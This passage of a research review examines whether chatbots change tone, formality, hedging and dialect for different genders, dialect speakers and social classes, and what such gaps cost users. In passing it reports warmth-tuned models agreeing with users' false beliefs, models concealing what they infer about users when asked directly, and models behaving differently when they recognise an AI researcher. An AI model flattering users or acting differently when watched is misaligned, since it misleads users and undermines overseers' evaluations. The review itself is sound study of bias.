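Van Koevering and Field also asked GPT-4 to compare the writers of paired documents, and again they don't mention removing the openings. The check covered 105 pairs of GPT-4's own answers, all job applications or resignation letters. GPT-4 judged the writer of the men's-style document more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the women's-style document more competent in 11, with 67 ties and two unusable answers. For "smarter", the counts were 28 for the men's style, 13 for the women's style and 64 ties. The results were closer for seniority (45 to 34) and power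 (39 to 34). Van Koevering told Dunham that the AI picked the men's-style output "most of the time", which is correct only if ties are excluded. The researchers describe this check as preliminary.

### Requests that women and men really wrote

Requests that people wrote themselves avoid the problems of rewriting. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected 90 conversations about Python code, mostly from students and university staff. The 13 women used more personal pronouns and hedging verbs than the 15 men, and their most frequent word pair was "can you". But the styles overlapped heavily. Both groups preferred indirect requests, and a classifier trained to predict gender from the prompts was right only about 60% of the time.

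The researchers then sent 34 of the prompts to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The quality of the code didn't differ between women's and men's prompts, or between direct and indirect ones. But in a separate experiment with deliberately gender-coded prompts, the style affected the length and maintainability of the code.

These results are what we would expect if artificial rewrites exaggerate a difference that is slight in real life. But the evidence is weak, because the samples are tiny and code quality is a poor proxy for the tone of an email. The results could easily be the same even if there were a natural gap of a tenth of a grade level in workplace writing.

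### Dialect

Dialects can differ from standard English more visibly than women's and men's styles differ from each other. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found that in tests of models including GPT-5.2, dialect often changed yes-or-no advice and salary suggestions, while names associated with Black and White people made almost no difference. These findings concern content rather than style, but they give a reason to test style by dialect as well as by name.

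In an early study, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether the style of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 changes with the user's variety of English. They gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties and looked for ten distinctive features of each variety in the replies. The replies retained 78% of the features of Standard American English and 72% of those of Standard British English. The figures were 16%, 13% and 10% for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English, and between 2% and 4% for Irish, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American English.

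Standard American features, such as the final "s" in "that helps", are part of ChatGPT's default English and would appear whoever had written, so the 78% isn't evidence that it adapted to Americans. Even British spelling mostly disappeared. It was recognizable in about 45% of the British writers' messages but only about 5% of the replies.

Native speakers then rated replies to messages in their own variety on 5-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, replies to the other eight scored 25% higher for demeaning content, 19% higher for stereotyping, 15% higher for condescension and 9% lower for comprehension. These are relative changes, so a rise from 1.6 to 2.0 points would be 25%. Replies to the other eight also scored about 10% higher for respect, which is odd given the other ratings. Replies to African American English were rated no worse for stereotyping than replies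 to the standard varieties.

Asking the model to match the writer's style did not fix this. GPT-3.5's replies became less formal, but their ratings fell by 6% for comprehension and rose by 9% for stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations were 10% better on comprehension than GPT-3.5's and seemed warmer, but stereotyping rose by another 18%. One Singaporean rater found the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy", but some Nigerian raters enjoyed the replies.

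These ratings are useful because they come from the people concerned, but they don't isolate the effect of dialect. The British and American messages came from Reddit, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and the Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan and Nigerian ones were personal letters. A reply to a letter may feel more condescending than a reply to a Reddit post for reasons unrelated to dialect. Each variety also had its own raters, and people in different countries may use a 5-point scale differently.

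### Matched requests in several Englishes

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, removed the first of these problems by writing each of 287 requests in standard American English, six other varieties, and formal and informal versions of standard English. The differences can be slight. The African American English version of one request has "who keep dragging me to the movies" where the standard version has "keeps", and two other changes of similar size.

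To measure how far the replies move toward the user, they calculate a convergence ratio:

convergence ratio = (dialect features in replies to the dialect version − dialect features in replies to the standard version) ÷ (the same difference between the two versions of the request)

A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. Suppose the dialect version of a request uses dialect features in half of the places where they could occur, and the standard version never does. If replies to the dialect version use them in a tenth of such places, and replies to the standard version never do, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Phrases that a reply copies from the request don't count. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, much of the apparent retention was such copying, such as repeating the name of a Kenyan dish.

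Kou and colleagues tested five deployed chatbots as well as many open models. The deployed chatbots gave these results:

| What the user wrote in | Convergence ratio |
|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.116 to 0.502 |
| British spelling | 0.089 to 0.207 |
| Informal standard English | at most 0.053 |
| African American English | at most 0.009 |

The ratios for Pidgin and British spelling use features per 100 words instead of the share of places where a feature could appear, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other two. Even so, the chatbots adapted somewhat to some users and hardly at all to speakers of African American English. The open models, at least, were able to adapt more to these speakers than they did. OLMo 2 7B used the features of African American English at 57% of their natural rate when asked to, but at only 1% by default.

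Formality is a more direct measure of tone. After training on preferred answers, OLMo 2 7B still became more formal for users who wrote formally (a ratio of 0.141) but hardly more casual for those who wrote casually (0.009). If that holds for other models, people who usually write formally will get somewhat more formal answers, and everyone else will get the default tone.

Two other studies also found that models avoid African American English. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini excerpts from recorded interviews and had them write the next turn. A classifier looked for five grammatical features of the dialect and found at least one in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14% of the speakers' real ones. The 14% is based on only 100 turns, so the true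 rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Gemini with reasoning turned on recognized the dialect best but used it least. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models tended to prefer a standard continuation to one in dialect, even after the start of a tweet in African American English. The preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

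In both of these tests, a model continues someone's words, whereas a chatbot normally answers them. Switching dialect is a mistake when a writing assistant finishes a user's sentence, but a chatbot that replies in standard English may well be doing what the user wants. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower when their replies contained more features of the dialect.

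A low convergence ratio is therefore not a harm in itself, and it doesn't show whether speakers of a dialect get shorter, simpler or more condescending answers. To find out, a study would need to combine Kou and colleagues' matched requests with Fleisig and colleagues' ratings by native speakers. Many other dialect studies examine how models judge people, which falls outside first-person fairness. For example, Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which ten models assessed possible tenants, neighbors and roommates.

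### Social class

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined class in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, using somewhat newer models (GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 30B). They collected Reddit posts and YouTube video captions and gave each model the first 25 words of each text to complete. They then used 94 measures of style to compare each completion with what the person had written.

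The models' completions reproduced part of the difference between the groups. For example, their completions of lower-class texts were more informal, with more pronouns and adverbs. On most other measures the models adapted little or inconsistently, and telling them to keep the style, tone and diction of the opening changed almost nothing.

Naming the writer's class had a much larger effect, but often one that didn't match how people of that class wrote. All four models then exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than lower-class writers did and longer words than upper-class writers did. Mistral and Qwen wrote longer texts for the upper class, although upper-class writers actually wrote less.

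Bassignana and colleagues also state that models imitate upper-class style better, but the evidence for this is slim. It comes from an additional test with Gemma alone, in which the gap appeared when the researchers lengthened the opening to 80 words.

The class labels are also guesses. The researchers looked for lower-class writers in forums and videos about poverty, frugality and benefits, and for upper-class writers around hobbies such as golf and sailing. This method would put a frugal lawyer or an electrician who plays golf in the wrong group. The two groups' Reddit posts differ by only 0.14 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level (7.04 and 7.18), and some of that difference may come from the topics' vocabulary. It isn't surprising that 25 words of such similar writing had little effect.

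Completing a person's post is also a different task from answering that person, so the study can't show whether poorer users get plainer replies. Its most useful result for deployers is that stating a class and telling the model to write as someone of that class together changed the style far more than the person's own words did. A system prompt that describes the customer as low-income might have a similar effect, though the study didn't test one. In Van Koevering and Field's experiment, by contrast, wording had an effect but a name did not.

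## Why would a model's style follow group lines?

A chatbot's style could differ between groups for at least four reasons. The model may copy how the user writes. It may infer who the user is and adjust its style accordingly. Its training may have rewarded some styles over others. Or a stored profile may supply facts about the user that the model would otherwise have to guess. All four can shape the same answer, but they call for different remedies. For example, telling a model to ignore the user's gender won't stop it from copying the hedges in the user's messages.

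### Mirroring

If mirroring is the cause, women and men get different answers only because they write their requests differently. A man who hedges would get the same looser answers as a woman who hedges, and the style of answers should change with the style of requests.

Van Koevering and Field tested this on GPT-4's answers to the workplace requests that they had rewritten in women's and men's style. For each measure, they fitted a straight line that predicts the answer's score from the request's score. They then calculated R², the share of the variance (spread) in the answers that the line accounts for:

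R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line ÷ sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 0 means that the request's score doesn't help predict the answer's score, and an R² of 1 means that the request's score predicts it perfectly. With a single predictor, R² is also the square of the standardized coefficient, which is how many standard deviations the answer's score changes when the request's score rises by one standard deviation.

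| Measure | Emails: coefficient (R²) | Job applications: coefficient (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | −0.255 (6.5%) | −0.434 (18.8%) |
| Flesch Reading Ease | +0.283 (8.0%) | +0.504 (25.4%) |
| Grade level | +0.058 (0.3%) | +0.272 (7.4%) |
| Formality | +0.285 (8.1%) | +0.170 (2.9%) |
| Politeness | +0.184 (3.4%) | +0.185 (3.4%) |

The highest R² for any measure of complexity was 34%, for the number of different words in job applications. No measure of style exceeded about 8%. The main text gives 3.7% for formality in emails, but the coefficient of 0.285 in the appendix implies 8.1%. Van Koevering and Field conclude that simple mirroring can't explain the differences between answers to the two styles.

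That seems right for length. The coefficients are negative, so longer requests got shorter answers, perhaps because people who paste in a draft want it tidied and people who write one line want a whole letter. The 34% is less clear because its coefficient is positive, while the coefficient for word count in the same job applications is negative. Requests with more words nearly always contain more distinct words, so one of the two signs is probably wrong.

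The coefficients for readability and formality are positive, as mirroring predicts. A low R² doesn't show that mirroring is unimportant, because much of the variance in the answers comes from what the requests are about, and only a small part comes from the gap between the two styles. GPT-4's emails, for example, differed in formality by about 3 points. If the scores had a standard deviation of 8, the style of the request would account for (3 ÷ 2)² ÷ 8², or 3.5%, of the variance. A predictor with an R² of 8% could then account for the entire gap.

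A more informative approach would be to measure how much the emails changed between the two versions of each request. The requests differed by 15 points of formality on average, and the emails differed by about a fifth as much, which looks like partial mirroring.

Copying could also work in two steps. The model might repeat some of the request's hedges, and the hedges might then change the answer's length or reading level. Mediation analysis separates this route from all others:

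total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is the number of hedges that women's style adds to the answer, and b is each hedge's effect on the outcome when the style of the request stays the same. In emails, answers averaged 1.5 hedges for women's style and 1.0 for men's, so a was about 0.5. If each hedge lowered the grade level by 0.1 (an invented figure), the hedges would account for 0.05 of the roughly 0.35-grade gap, or one-seventh.

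Van Koevering and Field analyzed hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives together, repeating the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the data. They found partial mediation for only a few outcomes. This is plausible because women's-style email requests had 5.7 more hedges than men's-style ones, but the answers had only 0.5 more. However, they report how well the four features predict each outcome instead of the products a × b, so the share of the gap that the features mediate is unknown. Their highest R², 34% for email length, is also partly circular because longer emails have room for more hedges.

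Neither test can rule out that the model mirrors the request's overall register. In a model's training data, casual messages usually get casual replies. A model could therefore respond to "let's" and "together" with short sentences and plain words without repeating either word. In the same way, hedges in the request would affect the answer's grade level even if the request's own grade level did not predict it.

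A stronger test would be to predict each measure of the answer from all the features of the request at once, then check whether adding the label "women's style" improves the prediction. Another would be to use requests that are casual in ways that have little to do with gender, such as missing capitals. If those made the answers equally informal, gender would not be needed to explain the effect. Until somebody runs such tests, the simplest explanation for the rewriting results is that the model mirrors the register of the request.

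Mirroring is not a general explanation, because models mirror selectively. GPT-4's answers didn't become more polite when the requests did, and chatbots hardly adopt African American English.

### An inferred user model

A model processes text in layers. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. An inferred user model is information about the user, such as age, gender or education, that the model derives from cues like a name or a way of writing and holds in these activations. If this information causes the model's style to vary between users, researchers should be able to read the attribute from the activations. Different cues to the same attribute should have similar effects on style, and changing the attribute in the activations should change the style of the answer even when the text of the request stays the same.

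#### Probing, patching and steering

Van Koevering and Field began by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations inside Llama 3.2 3B. The model has 28 layers, each with 3,072 activations (numbers) per token. They ran 2,068 requests with sign-off names through the model, half in each style, and averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in a request. For each layer, they then trained a probe to distinguish the two styles using a weighted sum of the 3,072 averages. On requests held back from training, the best probe identified the style with 98.8% accuracy, at layer 5. The best probe for the gender of the sign-off name reached 71.7%, also at layer 5.

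The probe's 98.8% accuracy doesn't show that the model infers the writer's gender, because the probe may be separating the emails by their surface words. GPT-4 put almost three times as many hedges in the women's-style emails as in the men's-style ones, and about 40 times as many tag questions, so a script that counts "maybe" and "isn't it" could also sort most of them.

The lower accuracy for names doesn't show that the model represents them weakly, because a name is only one or two tokens and contributes very little to an average over the whole request, while the features of a style are spread throughout. The probe could also have memorized the names individually, since there were only 20. Oddly, the probes did no better than chance at layer 0, before any processing, even though an average of the raw word representations should be enough to identify a request with nine hedges.

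Van Koevering and Field suggest that the model may use register as a proxy for gender, because it encodes names and register in the same layer. However, they also say that the two lie in largely separate directions within that layer. An obvious test would be to train a probe on names and apply it to requests without names, but they don't report doing this. If the probe labeled the hedged requests as women's, the model would have something like a shared representation of gender.

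A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. Activation patching is meant to test that. The researchers ran the women's-style version of a request, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the men's-style version, and let the model continue. They then measured how much its predictions for the next token had changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

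Here p and q are the probabilities of each possible token in the two runs, and identical predictions give 0. The effect was strongest in layers 0 to 7, at about 6.4 to 6.6, and fell to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22.

The researchers conclude that the early layers cause the effect of style. But replacing the activations at the first layer is almost the same as typing in the other request, so a large effect there is unsurprising. A divergence of 6.5 also means that the two runs' probabilities for a typical token differ by a factor of several hundred, which suggests that patching may have garbled the output instead of shifting its style. Swapping activations between two different requests in the same style would show how much of the effect comes from gendered wording, but the researchers report no such control.

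The final experiment used steering, which adds a direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while it writes. The direction was the average difference between the two styles' activations. Steering toward women's style made the model hedge heavily ("I'm not sure if") at +15 and repeat only "you" at +30. Steering toward men's style produced formatting errors at −15 and strings of pronouns at −30. The direction evidently has something to do with hedging. But if it represented the user's gender, steering toward men's style should have produced a normal, more formal email at some strength, and neither −15 nor −30 did.

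#### Do models guess who the user is?

Other studies give better evidence that models represent the user's traits internally. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, an early study of Llama 2 Chat 13B, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify a user's age, gender, education or class from the model's activations. They used 13,900 chats in which language models played the users, and the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate. The researchers then shifted the activations toward different groups and asked GPT-4 to match the resulting answers to the groups. It matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of questions. But the researchers had chosen questions whose answers might depend on the attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, so this result mostly shows changes in content rather than style.

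Their evidence on style comes from 19 people who tried a chatbot with controls for these attributes. Three said the answers were more detailed when they set the gender to male, and another found them "much shorter" after changing the education level or class. These are a few people's impressions of an old model, and the controls may affect the answers much more than an ordinary conversation would.

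Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained their probes only on introductions, some that described the user, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and some that revealed nothing. They then scripted 14,000 chats in which a user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. When the items were stereotypically Asian, such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2 9B labeled the user Asian in up to 98.8% of chats, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Because the training data contained only introductions, the probes can't simply have learned to match words like "miso soup" with the label "Asian". But they might still be detecting that the chat is about Asian food, not that the user is Asian.

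When users' interests clashed with stereotypes of their stated gender, the probe for Llama indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of chats. Steering the activations toward the stated identity largely corrected this. For users who hadn't stated an identity, steering toward "no information" worked badly, and the models' stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

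A deployer can't find such inferences by asking the chatbot. After chats that fit a group's stereotype but in which users never stated their identity, the models named that group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?"

Real conversations give models far less information about the user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on requests that began with an explicit cue about the user. On similar requests, the probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. F1 penalizes missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On natural chats, the probes scored only 0.39 to 0.43, measured against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user rather than the user's real identity. So a probe that reads stated identities almost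 perfectly may still miss most of what the model infers from an ordinary chat. On average, the three models represented their user as male, European and middle-income, though with low confidence.

Models are also poor at guessing users' attributes. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning model Kimi K2.6 guessed seven attributes of users from 7,481 real chats. Only its guesses about gender and English proficiency did better than always naming the most common group. Probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B usually did only slightly better than chance.

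A poor guesser can still treat individuals very differently. Suppose a chatbot's answers are one grade level simpler for users whom the model takes to be women, and that it takes 60% of women and 40% of men to be women. The average gap between women and men is then:

gap = effect of the guess × (share of women it labels women − share of men it labels women) = 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2 grades

A tester who compared only group averages would find a trivial gap, even though 40% of women and 40% of men got an answer in a style meant for someone else.

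Groups can also get different styles because they ask about different things, even if the model never guesses a user's group. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 study, the topic of an earlier conversation predicted the models' later advice better than any attribute of the user did. The study measured salary suggestions and yes-or-no answers, not style, but topic could easily affect style in the same way. In one of its datasets, women talked more about cooking and travel, and men more about artificial intelligence and sports. If chats about recipes lead to warmer answers, women will get warmer answers on average. A test that swaps only names would also miss this difference.

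Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, come closest to linking a model's inference about a user to its behavior. They compared conversations that contained demographic cues with matched neutral ones in five models. A signal in the activations tracked changes in the models' recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87, and removing the signal could suppress a cue's influence. However, recommendations are content rather than style, and nobody has yet shown the same for tone or reading level in ordinary chats.

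In one case, a guess about the user changed the form of a frontier model's answers. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In their tool, one copy of the model turns an activation into a description in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy do this.

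The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from subtle, spurious cues that the user was not a native English speaker. In one chat the user mentioned vodka, but the model had represented "Russian" before that word, and it still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Such descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers also checked the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English and paired with answers still in the original language, which had accidentally trained the model to look for signs that a user writing in English was a native speaker of another language.

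### Preference training

Data errors are not the only way in which training can shape style. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual setup, a difference in scores corresponds to a probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

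P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Training on human ratings can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose raters choose a reply in standard English over an equally good one in dialect 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in score is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.2. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of a standard reply by e^(0.2 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4. If the original model replied in dialect 20% of the time, the trained one would do so about 3% of the time.

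Preference training of this kind should produce one house style for everybody. Users whose language is close to that style would find it familiar, while others would get answers that sound less like them. For the answers to differ between groups, the scores would have to depend on the prompt as well as the answer. For example, raters might score gentle answers higher when a request is hedged and brisk answers higher when it is direct.

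In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. The models picked the better answer less often in the translated version, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. A chatbot trained on these models' scores gets less reliable guidance on what makes a good answer in that dialect.

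The reward models also preferred standard English regardless of the prompt's dialect. The preference ranged from d = 0.39 to 0.96 for prompts in standard English and from 0.34 to 0.85 for prompts in African American English. In 13 of the 17 models, it was slightly weaker for prompts in African American English, but it never reversed. This is the opposite of mirroring, and it fits the finding that chatbots almost never reply in African American English.

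It is unclear how much of this preference is a reaction to dialect. The rules produced text that can look unnatural. In an earlier validation of the rules for pronunciation spellings, raters scored the results about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model might mark such text down for the same reason it marks down typos. On text that people had written themselves, mostly tweets, the preference disappeared or reversed. Nine models scored the African American English versions higher, six scored the standard versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. That test is also flawed, because reward models normally score responses to prompts, and Mire and colleagues had no prompts to go with the tweets.

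OpenAI measured a drop in gender stereotypes after reinforcement learning, which is also evidence against preference training as the main source of differences between groups. However, training could reduce stereotypes without changing a slight difference in warmth.

### Profiles that turn weak cues into strong ones

A stored user profile can enlarge a gap without any change in the model. In the example of the poor guesser, the gap was 0.2 grades because the model labeled 60% of women and 40% of men as women. If the deployer inserts each customer's gender from a sign-up form, and the model treats it the same way as its own guess, those shares become 100% and 0%, and the gap grows to a full grade.

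A memory feature could do something similar by recording a hint as fact. Suppose a user asks about a knitting pattern and the chatbot's summary records "User is a woman". Every later chat would then begin with that statement, whether or not it is true. Tonneau and colleagues use lines in this format, such as "User is a Black male", to tell a model a user's identity explicitly. Models can retain a stated identity as a chat continues. In the 2025 experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, probes could still detect it in Llama with over 90% accuracy after six further exchanges, though accuracy for age in OLMo 2 fell to 67%.

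Software can also supply cues that nobody meant as personalization. Programs that let a model act as an agent, such as Claude Code, put the user's email address into the text the model receives. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher. For instance, they may report less confidence about their own behavior. That isn't a demographic difference, but an email address often contains a first name and surname, and sometimes a country or an employer.

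Some of these details do appear in the answer. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), researchers added demographic cues to programming problems and compared the models' written reasoning with their final answers. Greeting references appeared in 19.2% of the reasoning but 65.4% of the answers, and text in the user's native language appeared in 9.9% of the reasoning but 32.5% of the answers. References to nationality were more common in the reasoning (30.2%) than in the answers (8.6%). A deployer would therefore underestimate the changes in tone by reading only the reasoning, and miss how often nationality came up by reading only the answers.

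The evidence is mixed on whether stronger cues have stronger effects. Naming a writer's social class changed models' style more than the writer's own words did, but a sign-off name changed GPT-4's emails less than wording did, so stating a fact explicitly doesn't guarantee a larger effect. How the model receives the fact may also matter, since ChatGPT stereotyped more when it got the name from Memory than from Custom Instructions. None of these experiments compared the style of answers with and without a real customer profile.

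Profiles usually contain several facts, which makes their effect hard to predict from tests of single cues. Yan and colleagues found that when a conversation contains several demographic cues, the model's internal signals largely combine, but the changes in its output don't simply add up. A shop that has tested the effects of customers' names and ages separately could still get unexpected responses when its system prompt includes both.

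## What does a difference in style cost or give the user?

Most studies of style gaps score only the chatbot's text. To learn how a gap helps or harms people, researchers have to check whether the answers stay correct when the style changes, or observe what users and their readers do with them. They have done this for warmth and dialect, but hardly at all for careers, where the harm might be most serious.

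### Drafts that users send under their own names

When a chatbot writes someone's email or job application, readers judge the sender by the style of the text. Van Koevering and Field suggest that plainer drafts could reinforce stereotypes about women's competence and make what women send less authoritative. This is conjecture, because no recruiter or manager judged the drafts. The only evidence about impressions is their preliminary check, in which GPT-4 called most pairs ties but otherwise tended to rate the men's-style writers as more competent and smarter.

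Chance alone would produce preferences this strong about 3% of the time for each question. But GPT-4 answered four questions about every pair, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1.25%, and neither result meets it. The check also left out emails, where the effect of wording was clearest. Even a reliable result would only describe GPT-4's preferences, and a recruiter with a hundred applications to read might prefer the plainer letter.

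Users may also spend effort rewriting drafts that don't sound like them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026) studied this with 81 people. Each participant picked six kinds of personal writing, such as wedding vows or an apology, then wrote two of the texts alone and edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for the other four. The researchers used a model that recognizes authors by their style to measure how similar the texts were.

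Participants' edits moved the chatbot's drafts toward their own style (g = 0.55, where g is nearly the same as Cohen's d), but the edited texts were still much closer to the chatbot's style than to the participants' (g = 1.43). The participants didn't notice this and rated the edited drafts as just as representative of themselves as the texts they had written alone. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would rather edit a draft than write alone in future. The study didn't test whether friends or relatives would notice the difference.

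Baumler and colleagues also planned to test whether people from marginalized groups have to edit more if they want their identity to come across. Some edits may be signs of this, such as changing American spellings to British ones or adding religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. But the comparison by race and ethnicity included only 10 non-Hispanic White participants and 23 Hispanic or non-White participants who wanted that identity to show. One style model placed the original drafts closer to the White participants' own writing (d = 1.08), while another placed them closer to the other group's (d = 0.54). The study therefore doesn't establish which group has to edit more, or whether there is any difference.

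Distance from the draft is also only a rough measure of effort, since some people fix a large mismatch and others leave it alone. Everybody started from the same default style, because o4-mini showed no sign of adapting to participants' notes, so any unequal burden came from that uniform style rather than from adaptation.

### Confident and hedged wording

A hedge is a warning to be careful, so a group that gets more hedges might act on fewer answers. Whether that hurts them depends on how often the answers are right. Suppose that users follow 80% of plainly worded answers and 60% of hedged ones, and that 90 answers in 100 are right in both cases (all invented figures). Users who get plain wording will follow 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and users who get hedges will follow 54 and 6. The hedges make them miss 18 right answers and avoid 2 wrong ones. Hedges would help if they appeared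 mainly on wrong answers.

Experimental evidence suggests that wording changes how much people rely on an answer. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which warm phrases made people more willing to rely on moderately confident answers. But none of the studies that found hedging gaps between groups measured whether those gaps changed what users did. The gaps are also small. In the career-advice study, GPT-4 gave younger men about one more hedge per three answers than it gave older US-born women.

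### Warmth and accuracy

A warmer tone can make answers less accurate, so a difference in style can become a difference in content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. They told GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned (briefly trained further) five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each warm model and its original answered 1,625 questions with verifiable answers.

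| Question set | What it tests | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training added 7.4 points on average for plain questions. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with a user's false belief is called sycophancy.

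Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in their error rates from 7.4 points to 7.0. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

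The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported the same average rise but tested the cold style on only two models. In that version, the warm models did significantly worse than the cold ones in about 90% of conditions. The figure is 79% in the 2026 version, which adds a cold GPT-4o. The later title is also more cautious, with "can reduce" in place of "makes".

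In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control that both versions lack by fine-tuning models on the original replies with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how much accuracy fell on three of the same question sets, averaged over the three models.

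| Question set | Fall with unchanged tone (points) | Fall with warm tone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| MedQA | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The models got worse by about the same amount whether or not the tone changed. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short, factual test questions, and conclude that warmth isn't the root cause.

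That conclusion is too strong for large models. In the earlier study, the cold versions that kept their accuracy were all larger models (Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o). The only model there that lost general knowledge after warmth training was the small Llama, which fell 8.6 points on a standard test. So any fine-tuning may harm small models, while warmth in particular harms large ones. To settle this, somebody would have to train the same model on warm, cold and unchanged replies.

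The format of the questions may matter too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave little room for a soothing but wrong reply. On TriviaQA, where models answer in their own words, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower than the versions with unchanged tone, but the warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points higher.

Most deployers set the tone with a system prompt rather than by fine-tuning, and prompts had mixed effects on accuracy. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in all its answers, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match and could reject a right answer in chatty wording. The same prompt raised Llama's score on math problems from 39% to 65% but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. The math gain is perhaps because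 the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model to reason. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content gave GPT-4o mini its best TriviaQA score.

The user's own tone can also affect the answer. When the researchers added an emotional remark to medical questions, the ordinary Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes offered crisis-support resources instead of an answer.

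None of these experiments compared demographic groups. In OpenAI's name test, GPT-4o-mini's career advice was friendlier for the female-sounding name in 53.5% of pairs. Even if every friendlier answer had the full 7.4-point increase in error rate from warmth training, women's error rate would be only about 0.5 points higher than men's (7.4 × (0.535 − 0.465)). The risk is much greater if a deployer deliberately gives one group a warmer chatbot, for example by telling it to be extra gentle with retired customers.

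### Being answered in one's own variety

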